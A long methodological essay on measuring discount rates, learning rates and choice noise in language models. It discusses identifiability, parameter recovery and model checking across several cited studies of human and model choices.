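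Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the two Qwen3 models that they were either a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances or a 36-year-old heroin user in outpatient treatment. The models answered with one word. The table's consistency column gives the share of answers that agree with the fitted k.

| Respondent | k per day | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | 89% |
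| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin users | 0.025 | 94% |

The models appear several times as patient as people. The heroin persona raises the discount rate k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the human difference. Three of the models have exactly the same k, which is a reason to check how the scoring works.

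### What 27 answers can distinguish

The questionnaire has only 10 possible k values, according to *The Resting-State Neural Network of Delay Discounting*, each with its own pattern of choices. The usual procedure, which *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations* describes, finds the best k separately for small, medium and large rewards and takes the geometric mean. Some of the items show where the 0.0016 comes from:

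| Today | Later | Wait | Extra for waiting | k at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 | 117 days | 2% | 0.00016 |
| $54 | $60 | 111 days | 11% | 0.0010 |
| $25 | $30 | 80 days | 20% | 0.0025 |
| $41 | $75 | 20 days | 83% | 0.041 |
| $25 | $60 | 14 days | 140% | 0.10 |
| $11 | $30 | 7 days | 173% | 0.25 |

A respondent who takes $54 now over $60 later, but waits for $30 rather than taking $25 now, has a k between 0.0010 and 0.0025. The score is the geometric midpoint of that range, 0.0016. Everyone in the range gets this score, whether they value $100 in 100 days at $80 or $91 today. The identical results for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude therefore show that they fall in the same range, but not that they are equally patient.

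The effect of the heroin persona is also smaller than one step of the scale, where neighboring levels differ by a factor of about 2.5. One or two changed answers could produce it, and two to four of each model's 27 answers already disagreed with its fitted k. The gap between the models with the stable-job persona and the human controls is much more reliable because it covers about two levels, or roughly six answers.

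A more serious weakness of the item list is that the items offering the most extra money also tend to have the shortest waits, and each step up in k comes with a larger premium. An agent that ignores the delay and waits whenever the later amount is at least 15 percent larger will answer all 27 items with perfect consistency and receive a k of 0.0016. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that the agent considered the delay.

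Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a further test that can expose an agent that wants the same percentage extra regardless of the wait. For each item, they kept the immediate amount and the wait fixed and changed the later amount, to as much as 20 times the immediate amount, until the model's answer flipped. A hyperbolic discounter would flip at the same k on every item. An agent that always wants 20 percent extra would flip at a k of 0.029 for a 7-day wait and 0.0011 for a 186-day wait.

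Qwen3-4B with the stable-job persona switched its choice on 26 of the 27 items, at a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. The median is seven times the model's questionnaire score and higher than that of human controls, so the model looks more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient on this test. An agent with a k of 0.657 would need more than five times the money to wait one week.

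When the model reasoned before answering, it switched between the immediate and the delayed reward on only 10 items. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Its average discount rate k still fell from 0.076 to 0.043, because items without a switch give no k and are left out of the average. The average therefore made the model look more patient when it had become less willing to wait. Anyone reporting an average k should also report how many items had no switch.

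Reasoning had a different effect on Qwen3-8B. When playing the heroin user, it chose the delayed reward on 22 of the 27 original items and gave explanations such as "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery." It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today. The model appears to have drawn on what people write about recovery, which made its choices less like those of the heroin users in the 1999 study.

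### Varying the wait and the premium separately

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used a better design for finding out whether a model responds to delay. One of their two sets of questions crossed seven pairs of amounts with six pairs of dates, so the same premium appeared with short and long waits. They then fitted

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where d is the extra delay, r is the premium as a fraction of the smaller amount, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If the agent discounts the future, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, and the premium it needs rises with the wait. For a hyperbolic discounter choosing between today and later, the indifference line is especially simple: r = kd.

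For most of the models, the premium did not rise consistently with the length of the wait. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it required a smaller premium for a longer wait, the opposite of what discounting predicts. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more money for longer waits both with and without reasoning, although the amounts differed between the two modes. A value of k fitted to the other models' choices would not measure a discount rate.

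The models in this study were fairly small, and larger ones may handle time better. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Several commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three from the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need to run a test like this one before they interpret a model's preference for later money as patience.

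### Whose patience the rate describes

The four studies framed the language models' choices differently. Fish and colleagues had the models choose on behalf of a user, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues had them answer the questionnaire as a person with a job or an addiction. The standard prompt in *Utility Engineering* asks which state of the world the model itself would prefer, while Tak and colleagues only told the models to choose an option.

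These differences may help explain why the estimates disagree so much. A k of 0.0016 per day is simple interest of about 58 percent a year, while Claude 4.5 Opus applied 5.3 percent when choosing for a user. On the questionnaire, an agent that applied 5.3 percent would wait on all 27 items, and one with a k of 0.0016 would take the immediate money on about nine. The disagreement can't all be attributed to the change of beneficiary, because the studies also differ in model versions, amounts and whether the models explained their choices. An auditor could isolate the effect of the beneficiary by repeating the same items and changing only who receives the money.

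Choosing for someone else may not involve patience at all. If a user can borrow and save at 5 percent, a later payment that returns more than 5 percent is the better choice even for an impatient user, who can borrow against it. A good adviser who knows nothing else about the user would therefore apply a discount rate close to the market interest rate. Fourteen of the 16 models in *EconEvals* had overall discount rates between 3.8 and 7.5 percent, which could reflect knowledge of ordinary interest rates.

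The models also changed their discount rate easily when told to. Fish and colleagues repeated the task but stated an interest rate for the user, and the 15 models they tested followed it in at least 94 percent of choices. Giving the user one of 36 names had no significant overall effect on the discount rates of six models. The estimates are most useful for describing what an assistant does for a user who hasn't mentioned a preference, and even then the user's circumstances might change them.

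### Stated money, future reward and training

People discount real and hypothetical money at similar rates, according to *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, so psychologists can often use hypothetical payments. That finding doesn't apply to a language model, because it receives nothing in either case and no time passes for it between the question and the payment.

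To measure how much weight an agent gives to future reward in its own work, an experimenter needs a task in which waiting for a larger reward means giving up an earlier one. Suppose an agent has 50 steps and earns one point per step. It can instead earn nothing for the first ten steps while it builds a tool, and then earn two points per step. Building the tool yields 80 points instead of 50, but an exponential discounter will build it only if its γ is above about 0.94 per step. An agent that doesn't build the tool may be impatient, or it may have failed to work out that building it earns more points overall. It may also value something other than points, which is hard to distinguish from impatience.

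None of these four studies links the answers about money to behavior in such a task. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the interest rates they report apply in other contexts, so a rate of 5 percent a year is a poor basis for predicting whether a coding agent will take shortcuts on a long project.

The discount factor used in training is a separate quantity that the developer sets. Schubert and colleagues, for example, used 0.8 for their small transformers. This factor influences what a network learns, but it applies to steps in the training task, not to the days mentioned in a prompt. A language model trained with a factor of 0.8 could still learn to choose the later payment every time if training rewarded that choice.

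## Checking whether the data can pin the parameters down

An agent that passes up a useful tool may be impatient, or it may care little about points. If both explanations predict the same choices on every trial of a task, running the task for longer won't distinguish them, and the parameters are unidentifiable in principle. More often, the parameters are unidentifiable only in practice, because two sets of values predict slightly different choices but the record has too few trials on which they differ. More data can fix the second problem, but the first requires a different task or an added assumption. In either case, a fitting program may return an estimate without any warning.

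### The trade-off between α and β

Suppose the values of X and Y both start at 0 and an agent receives a reward of 1 from X. The value of X rises to α, the learning rate, so the agent chooses X again with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where β sets how closely its choices follow its values. This probability depends only on the product of α and β, so an α of 0.3 with a β of 3 gives 0.711, and so does an α of 0.6 with a β of 1.5. Repeating the trial from the same starting values therefore can't distinguish a slow learner that follows its values closely from a fast learner that follows them loosely.

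If the agent chooses X again and gets nothing, the value of X falls to α(1 − α), which is 0.21 for the slow learner and 0.24 for the fast one. Multiplying by β gives 0.63 and 0.36, so their chances of switching to Y are now 0.348 and 0.411. We can therefore distinguish α from β mainly by using trials where a recent outcome contradicts an older one.

The difference between 0.348 and 0.411 is small, so an observer needs about 230 choices made after exactly this history to separate them by two standard errors. If the agent is a language model, the observer can collect these choices by resending the prompt.

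Suppose instead that the observer collects 50 choices after the win and 50 after both the win and the loss, from an agent with an α of 0.3 and a β of 3. The approximate standard errors are 0.41 for α and 3.6 for β, and the errors have a correlation of −0.97. The product αβ is much better determined, with a value of 0.9 and a standard error of 0.31. If the observer fixes α at 0.3 and estimates only β, the standard error of β falls to 0.84, but this improvement comes entirely from the assumption about α.

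Some tasks make the trade-off worse. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the outcomes were deterministic, and the learning rate (α) and softmax parameter were so strongly anti-correlated that the researchers could not estimate both. They fixed α at 0.06 for everyone, then repeated the model comparison with six values of α between 0.01 and 0.20. The remaining parameters passed a recovery test with correlations above 0.99, but that test can't support the value of α because the researchers had fixed it in advance.

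### When an agent almost never varies its choices

The Fisher information measures how much one choice reveals about a parameter. For β, it depends on the difference ΔV between the values of two options and on the probability p of choosing the better one. A small change in β changes p by ΔV·p(1 − p) times that amount, and the variance of a single choice is p(1 − p). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives the information per choice:

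ΔV²·p(1 − p)

The standard error after n choices is 1/√(n × this information). The table uses a ΔV of 0.5 and assumes the observer already knows α. Its last column compares how much information a choice gives about α, assuming that α affects ΔV equally in each row.

| β | Probability of the better option | Standard error of β after 100 choices | Information about α, relative to β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
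| 1 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 30 | 0.01 |

When β is 20, even the standard error of 30 understates the uncertainty. More than 99 percent of such records contain no choice of the worse option, and for those the likelihood keeps rising with β and has no maximum. The observer can then conclude only that β is probably above 7, since a lower value would produce 100 straight choices of the better option less than 5 percent of the time.

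The learning rate α is hard to estimate when an agent's choices are very noisy. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* tested recovery with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and β from 1 to 36, and recovered all the parameters well except when β was very low, meaning that choices were very noisy. In a simulation by Ostwald and colleagues, when the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and depended mostly on decision noise. An auditor who compared two noisy agents with this model could mistake a difference in noise for a difference in learning rate.

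A language model sampled at temperature 0 is the extreme case. Its β is in effect infinite, and resending the prompt adds almost no new information. Both the *CogBench* survey and the relative-reward experiments by Hayes and colleagues used this setting. Because the sampling adds no randomness, a finite β fitted to such choices describes how badly the choice model predicts them.

The observer can still learn something about α by varying the history. Suppose X has given a reward of 1 twice and then 0, while Y has given a reward of 1 once. With starting values of 0, an agent that always takes the higher-valued option picks X if α is below 0.38 and Y if it is above. Adding a second reward of 0 for X lowers the threshold to 0.25. An agent that picks X in the first case and Y in the second must have an α between 0.25 and 0.38, provided it follows the update rule and has no preference for either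 label. Testing more histories would narrow the range.

Without careful design of the choice problems, models fitted to deterministic choices can give contradictory descriptions of the same behavior. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models three pairs of gambles, each framed once as gains and once as losses. They fitted prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice in which one exponent sets how value changes with the amount of money and another sets how probabilities are weighted. When the prompt stated the odds, Olmo-3-7B-Think had fitted exponents of 1.33 and 1.16, which describe an agent that seeks risk and gives small probabilities too little weight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 0.85 and 0.82, which describe an agent that avoids risk and gives small probabilities too much weight. Yet both sets of values favor the gamble with the higher average payoff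 in all three gain pairs, and both fits matched the choices almost perfectly. Three pairs are too few to determine the exponents of an agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

Marks and Vollberg (2026) handled this problem well in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. In most versions of their stock-trading task, the models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99 percent of the time, so they reported a loss-aversion estimate only for the one condition in which choices varied appreciably. Near-deterministic choices also undermine comparisons between runs. In the planet task of Wang and colleagues, β was at its upper limit and its reliability was about zero.

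### Confounds that more data cannot remove

Choice data can't separate β from the scale of reward. Suppose an agent treats a payoff r as worth g times r. All its learned values are then g times as large, and the softmax rule multiplies them by β, so the choices depend only on the product βg. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (Van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) uses this example to show that β is identifiable only because researchers set g to 1 without saying so. The paper gives the remaining quantity as a ratio, but substituting the scaled values into the softmax gives a product. The learning rate α is unaffected, because multiplying every value by the same constant doesn't change the fraction of each error that the agent adds to its estimate.

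The same choices give a β of 3 if the researcher codes a payoff of 100 coins as 1, and 0.03 if it is coded as 100. Van Maanen and Miletić recommend stating the units of parameters. β is measured per coin, per point or per reward, so values from different studies must be converted to the same unit before they can be meaningfully compared.

Even with the same units, a lower β in one language model may mean that it chooses less consistently or that it responds less to the same payoffs. Offering larger payoffs doesn't distinguish the two, since that multiplies the values under both explanations. In a related study, van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 participants doing a detection task and made how cautiously they answered depend on an outside factor. With the usual scaling, the factor correlated with caution. When they fixed the strength of the signal instead, the factor correlated most strongly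 with noise in the same data. A claim that an intervention changed an agent's β depends on a similar convention about which quantity to fix.

Loss aversion, λ, is the extra weight an agent gives to losses. In standard prospect theory, a loss of x has the value −λx^s, where s is the exponent on money. When both options contain only losses, λ multiplies both their values, so the choice depends on β and λ only through their product, as Ge and colleagues point out. They replaced the two parameters with one β for gains and another for losses, and used the ratio of the loss β to the gain β as a rough measure of loss aversion.

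Every gamble in Ge and colleagues' study contained only gains or only losses. For such data, the standard version, with λ and a single β, is equivalent to the version with separate βs for gains and losses, since the β for losses equals βλ. But when fitted to the 360 human participants, the standard version gave an exponent on money of 0.04 and the two-β version gave 0.87. Ge and colleagues attribute this difference to the confounding of λ and β. The limits on the parameter search probably contributed too. The two-β version estimated a β of 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. Matching these values in the standard version would require a λ of about 0.0001, but the program did not allow any parameter below 0.01.

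A gamble with both a gain and a loss separates λ from β. An agent that is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 has a λ of 2, whatever its β, provided that s is 1 and the agent doesn't distort the probabilities. Without such gambles, the estimate of λ depends on the assumption that the agent chooses as consistently among losses as among gains.

Preference weights have the same problem. Suppose an agent scores hotels by a weighted sum of price and location. Weights of 2 and 1 with a β of 1 predict the same choices as weights of 4 and 2 with a β of 0.5. The researcher has to normalize the weights, for instance by making their absolute values sum to 1, and can then interpret them relative to one another. Fixed preferences among options need a constraint too, because adding the same amount to every option's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

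### What behavior leaves open about rewards

In a bandit experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and usually assumes that the agent values them as stated. Inverse reinforcement learning drops this assumption and tries to infer the rewards from the agent's policy, which is its probability of taking each action in each situation. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly what remains unknown about the rewards even with unlimited data.

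If an agent applies a softmax with a known β to the long-run value of each action, two kinds of change to the rewards leave its policy the same. The first moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average fixed. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same behavior as 5 and 5. The second, called potential shaping, adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a bonus of 900 on entry cancels a penalty of 1,000 one step later, because the agent discounts the penalty to 900.

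Neither change matters as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, since both preserve the ranking of all possible policies. Assuming the wrong β also preserves this ranking, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. But if an agent always acts optimally, its choices show which action is best but not by how much, so the observer can't rank the inferior policies except in trivial cases. Some randomness in an agent's choices therefore helps the observer here too.

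The guarantee fails when the observer applies the inferred rewards under a different discount factor or in a different environment. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.91, the bonus of 900 and the charge of 1,000 leave a net penalty of 10 for entering the place. If the odds of the two destinations change from even to 90:10, the rewards of 10 and 0 average 9, while the rewards of 5 and 5 still average 5. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the discount factor or the environment can make the inferred rewards as wrong as their measure allows. The proof concerns the worst case. An observer with good reason to rule out huge offsetting bonuses and charges would face less ambiguity, but that reason has to come from outside the observed behavior.

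Hyperbolic discounting adds another complication because the agent's preferences change over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point by buying a gym membership, loses 16 by exercising, and then gains 30 from the benefits. With k equal to 1 per step, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1 point. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so going home looks better.

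The agent's behavior depends on how it deals with this conflict. A "resolute" agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent buys the membership and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" agent foresees this and never joins. The rewards and the discount rate are the same in all three cases, so an observer also has to know which kind of agent it is.

Skalse and Abate show that even infinite data on the behavior of any of these agents generally leaves the agent's rewards too uncertain to predict what it would do with a different discount function. This holds in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, provided the two discount functions give the next step a different relative weight.

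The money questions used to measure patience avoid much of this problem because they state both amounts. In a longer task with unknown rewards, an exponential discounter that goes home instead of exercising may have a γ below 0.53, or it may be perfectly patient and find exercise worse than a loss of 30. Observing the same choice more often won't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether goals can be separated from the way an agent pursues them

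These theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which converts the rewards into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

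Behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards it is given and still output the observed policy. An agent that keeps visiting a planet where it loses coins may want coins but learn badly from losses, or it may want to lose coins and be choosing well. Someone who optimizes the wrong reward function on the agent's behalf could do very badly by the agent's true one.

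Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards, and they describe three absurd explanations that are close to the shortest possible:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for each action that the policy prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
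- The agent gets a penalty for each of those actions, and its planner seeks the lowest immediate reward.

Any program for a planner and rewards that fit the behavior can already generate the policy. Adding a few lines turns it into any of these three, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest program that fits. An explanation in which the agent has the opposite goals and a planner that pursues the opposite of its goals also fits the behavior, and it is only two minus signs longer than the true one.

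The bandit model has a small version of this mirror image. Reversing the signs of both g and β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so an agent that likes rewards and seeks value behaves exactly like one that dislikes rewards and avoids value. Researchers exclude the second agent by requiring β to be positive. This is a reasonable assumption about the agent, but no choice in the data could support it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people rely on them whenever they judge one another's motives.

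The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as an informal conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer goals from behavior. But a complicated explanation can be the shortest way to produce complicated behavior. The absurd explanations have to contain the policy. If the shortest program for the policy works through real goals and biases, the absurd explanations will be slightly longer than the true one. Similar reasoning would also suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, which many people would doubt.

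This reply weakens the case based on the three absurd explanations, but it doesn't address the mirror image, which is always about as simple as the truth. In physics, two formulations that differ by a double minus sign make the same predictions, so choosing either is harmless. The sign matters for goals because someone may act on the inferred goals without the planner that was inferred with them.

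The result therefore matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to say what an agent is trying to achieve, but little to one who only wants to forecast its choices in situations where its policy is already known, since all these explanations predict the same behavior there. An α fitted to slot-machine choices is an intermediate case, because it describes learning only if the agent was trying to win.

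### Testing recovery on simulated agents

Researchers can check for many of these problems by simulation before they interpret a fit. In a parameter recovery test, they choose parameter values, simulate an agent with those values on the real task, fit the simulated choices as they would the real ones, and compare the estimates with the chosen values. The simulation should have as many trials as the real data, because a parameter that can be estimated reliably from 1,000 trials may not be recoverable from 96.

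The usual measure of success is the correlation between known and recovered parameter values. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) call a correlation below 0.4 poor, 0.4 to 0.6 fair, 0.6 to 0.75 good and anything higher excellent. They fitted models to the choices of 548 people on five tasks, then simulated new data from the estimates. Recovery was good or excellent for every parameter except sensitivity to reward in one task, where the correlation was about 0.46.

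The correlation between true and estimated values is a weak test on its own, since it depends on how widely the true values vary. Suppose estimates of α have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is about 0.95. If they are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, it is 0.50, although the estimates are just as precise. Correlation also misses a constant bias. For runs of a single language model, which may all share the same true value, the average error and the spread of the errors are more informative.

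The known parameter values should cover the range of the real estimates. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) does this by simulating from each participant's fitted parameters. The test Zhang and colleagues ran for their exploration model covered only human-like values.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* also fitted each simulated dataset 15 times, using five starting points for each of three divisions of the data. If the 15 estimates disagree, either the search is getting stuck or very different parameter values fit about equally well.

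Adding parameters can make recovery much worse. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, tested the best model of each size from one parameter to nine. The recovery correlation fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. The seven-parameter model had the best BIC but a correlation of only 0.63, so the model chosen for its fit can still give poor estimates for individuals.

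Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models, as in Wilson and Collins's test of the BIC. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* simulated 150 participants from each of four models and repeated the test ten times. A confusion matrix shows how often each model is selected for data generated by each of the models. When recovery is good, nearly all selections fall on the diagonal, where the selected model is the one that generated the data.

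Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested model comparison on models of how good and bad outcomes change people's mood ratings, using 200 simulated participants and 75 outcomes. The comparison correctly identified models without an asymmetry between good and bad outcomes almost every time, even with as much noise as in the real ratings. But it also chose the simpler, symmetric model when an asymmetric one had generated the data, even with no noise. So if that comparison favored a symmetric model for real people, it would be no evidence that their moods respond symmetrically.

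These models predict mood ratings, so the result doesn't apply directly to α⁺ and α⁻ in a slot-machine task. But researchers need to run the same test before concluding from a model comparison that a language model learns equally from wins and losses.

Knowing the right kind of model doesn't guarantee accurate parameter estimates either. Xie simulated agents whose choices depended on both learned values and their own past choices. When learned values had little influence, the fit recovered neither their weight nor the learning rate well, even though it used the correct family of models and was given the noise and the reward scale. In a small pilot with a spatial task, the model that had generated the data did not always predict new data best, so testing on new runs, though a good defense against overfitting, can't always identify the process behind the choices.

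### Getting more information from each choice

An experimenter can also use the information formula to design a better task. For a given β, a choice gives the most information about β when ΔV is about 2.4/β, where the agent picks the better option roughly 92 percent of the time. For an agent with a β of 20, ΔV should be about 0.12. One hundred such choices reduce the standard error of β from 30 to about 3. The experimenter can't set the agent's values directly, but can make the payoffs of the two machines more similar or write histories that should leave the agent's values for them close together.

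More varied histories help with the trade-off between α and β. The record should include wins followed by losses, losses followed by wins, and different numbers of each, because these change how much an old outcome still counts. Tasks with different payoffs or structures can also rule out explanations that a single task leaves open. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity about rewards, although no set of environments solves the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

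Another option is to raise the sampling temperature, where the provider allows it. If all the randomness comes from sampling, a temperature of 2 turns a β of 20 into 10. One hundred choices with a ΔV of 0.5 then give a standard error of 4.9 for the original β, compared with 30 at temperature 1. However, higher temperatures may also produce more invalid answers.

Answer probabilities are better still. With a β of 20 and a ΔV of 0.5, the log-odds of the two answers are 10, so an observer who knows ΔV and can read the log-odds can recover β from one prompt. This works even for an agent that normally runs at temperature 0, if the provider reports the probabilities from before the temperature is applied. But the worse answer has a probability of only 0.005 percent, so it may not appear in a list of the 20 most likely tokens.

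Whatever the design, researchers should report how the errors in the estimates are correlated. If α⁺ and α⁻ each have a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of their difference is 0.19 when their errors have a correlation of −0.8, and 0.06 when the correlation is 0.8. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* checked this for its two learning rates. The fitted rates had a weak positive correlation, which is evidence that the fitting procedure didn't create the gap between them.

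Simulated agents can help show whether the fitting itself produces a correlation between two parameters. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* simulated choices from random parameter values and fitted the model to those choices. The recovered learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes had a correlation of −0.24 with the recovered β, which the paper treats as a possible weak trade-off. A correlation between parameters fitted to real people's choices is harder to interpret, because people who learn quickly might also choose less consistently. Runs of one language model with one prompt share the same weights and settings, so if estimates of α fall whenever estimates of β rise across runs, a trade-off in the fit is the more likely explanation.

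## Checking whether the fitted model is the wrong one

A parameter recovery test checks whether the fit works on simulated agents that follow the choice model, so it can't show whether a real agent follows that model. A real agent may choose quite differently, and the fit will still return parameter estimates, often with small standard errors.

Suppose an agent picks the better of two machines 90 percent of the time, whether their values differ by 0.2 or by 1. An observer collects 5,000 choices at each difference and fits a softmax rule to them. The best-fitting β is 2.97, with a standard error of 0.06. With this β, the rule predicts that the agent will pick the better machine 64 percent of the time at the small difference and 95 percent at the large one, instead of 90 percent at both. Ten times as many choices would reduce the standard error to 0.02 without improving either prediction. The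 standard error measures how precisely the data determine β if the agent follows a softmax rule, which this agent doesn't.

### A model that wins the comparison and still fails

Comparing models doesn't solve the problem, because it only ranks the models the researcher included. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. People and language models played 150 rounds of an inspection game as an employee who chooses to work or shirk. A program played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and adapting to the employee's behavior. The researchers compared a reinforcement learning model, which learns the value of working and shirking only from payoffs, with models of players who also predict the employer's moves. In the most sophisticated of these, called influence play, the employee considers how its choices will change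 what the employer does.

For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, the reinforcement learning model won. Sohail and colleagues then let each winning model play the game by itself and compared its behavior with the real behavior:

| Agent | Winning model | Works, real | Works, simulated | Switches, real | Switches, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
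| GPT-4.1 | reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting the employer first | influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

DeepSeek almost never worked, while the model fitted to its choices worked two thirds of the time. Yet that model had predicted DeepSeek's choices very well. Its score on choices left out of the fitting implies that it typically gave DeepSeek's actual choice a probability of about 0.95.

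Both results are possible because the score used DeepSeek's real history on every round. That history was almost all shirking, so the model kept predicting more shirking. When the model played alone, it occasionally worked. It probably learned from the payoffs that working was worthwhile, since the simulated players earned much more than DeepSeek did. A process that rarely or never tries working fits DeepSeek's behavior better than one that tries it and learns.

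This kind of simulation is a posterior predictive check. The researcher draws parameter values from the fit, simulates complete runs on the same task, and compares them with the real runs on measures chosen in advance. Sohail and colleagues accepted a match only if more than 97.5 percent of the simulated discrepancies were within 5 percentage points. The model fitted to GPT-5 passed on the rate of working but failed on switching, so it reproduced the average behavior but not the sequence of choices.

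A model with a bias term can match the overall share of each option without learning anything, so switching after wins and after losses is a better test of a learning model. The observer can count both directly from the record. It also helps to count switches separately after the first, second and third loss in a row. If the agent learns from losses, repeated losses should make it more likely to switch, whereas an agent acting purely from habit should show no such increase.

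Predicting the next choice and generating a whole run are separate tests, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call generating a run "a much stronger test" in *Centaur*. Their language model predicted new participants' choices better than specialized cognitive models did, with an average error of 0.44 against 0.56. It also explored at a human-like rate when it played the horizon task by itself. But its training data included that task, and it played near chance in the four-button task described earlier, which was new to it.

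### The rigid bandit players

In their planet study, Wang and colleagues generated choices from their fitted learning model but did not report how these compared with the real choices. Readers can still check the fit themselves, and some of the comparison needs only a calculator.

In the symmetric condition, where both planets paid off a quarter of the time, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had low fitted learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, and an average fitted β above 4.998, just under the cap of 5. Wang and colleagues interpret this as "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". In their account, an agent that learns slowly and almost always chooses the planet it values more develops a lasting preference for whichever planet happens to pay off early.

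If a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, as the paper's reward totals suggest, a β of 5 predicts a switching rate of about 22 percent for an agent that has visited only one planet. At the strictest setting, the actual switching rates after losses were 3 percent for DeepSeek and Gemini and 9 percent for GPT-4.1. With β at 5, the model predicts 3 percent only if the planets' values differ by about 0.70. With a learning rate of 0.2, a planet valued at 0.25 would need four wins in a row to produce that gap.

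The estimates are some evidence for this coding. If a win had counted as 100, a β of 0.2 would have made the choices almost deterministic. A β of 1 and a β of 5 would then have fit the data almost equally well, and the estimates would not have been so close to the limit.

The same β fits much better in the other condition, where one planet paid off three quarters of the time. A gap of 0.75 gives a predicted switching rate of about 2 percent, and the actual rates after losses were 2 percent for DeepSeek, 1 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for GPT-4.1. So when the payoff rate tripled, the predicted switching rate fell to a tenth of its previous value, while the actual rates hardly changed.

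Two other explanations fit the 3 percent better. One is that the agents followed their values far more strictly than the limit allowed. Suppose a learner always chooses the planet with the higher value and picks at random when the values tie. Both values start at 0, so it picks at random after each loss until its first win. The winning planet's value then stays above 0, so the learner never switches again. With a win rate of 25 percent, it has three losses on average before the first win and switches after half of them. That makes 1.5 switches in about 75 losses, or 2 percent.

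The other explanation is perseveration. Simple repetition from the first trial can't fully explain the choices, because the agents almost always started on X but often settled on Y. In at least 90 percent of the strict runs, the agent chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time, but the preferred planet varied between runs. X received 61 percent of Gemini's choices and about half of DeepSeek's, so some early outcomes must have moved the agents from X to Y. The strict learner just described would end up on X in 62.5 percent of runs if it always started there, which is close to Gemini's figure. But a habit that builds up after a few early trials would also produce this pattern.

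An observer could test whether an agent follows value or habit by giving it an edited history in which it chose X many times and mostly lost, and chose Y a few times and mostly won. An agent that strictly follows value should choose Y, while one that follows habit should keep choosing X.

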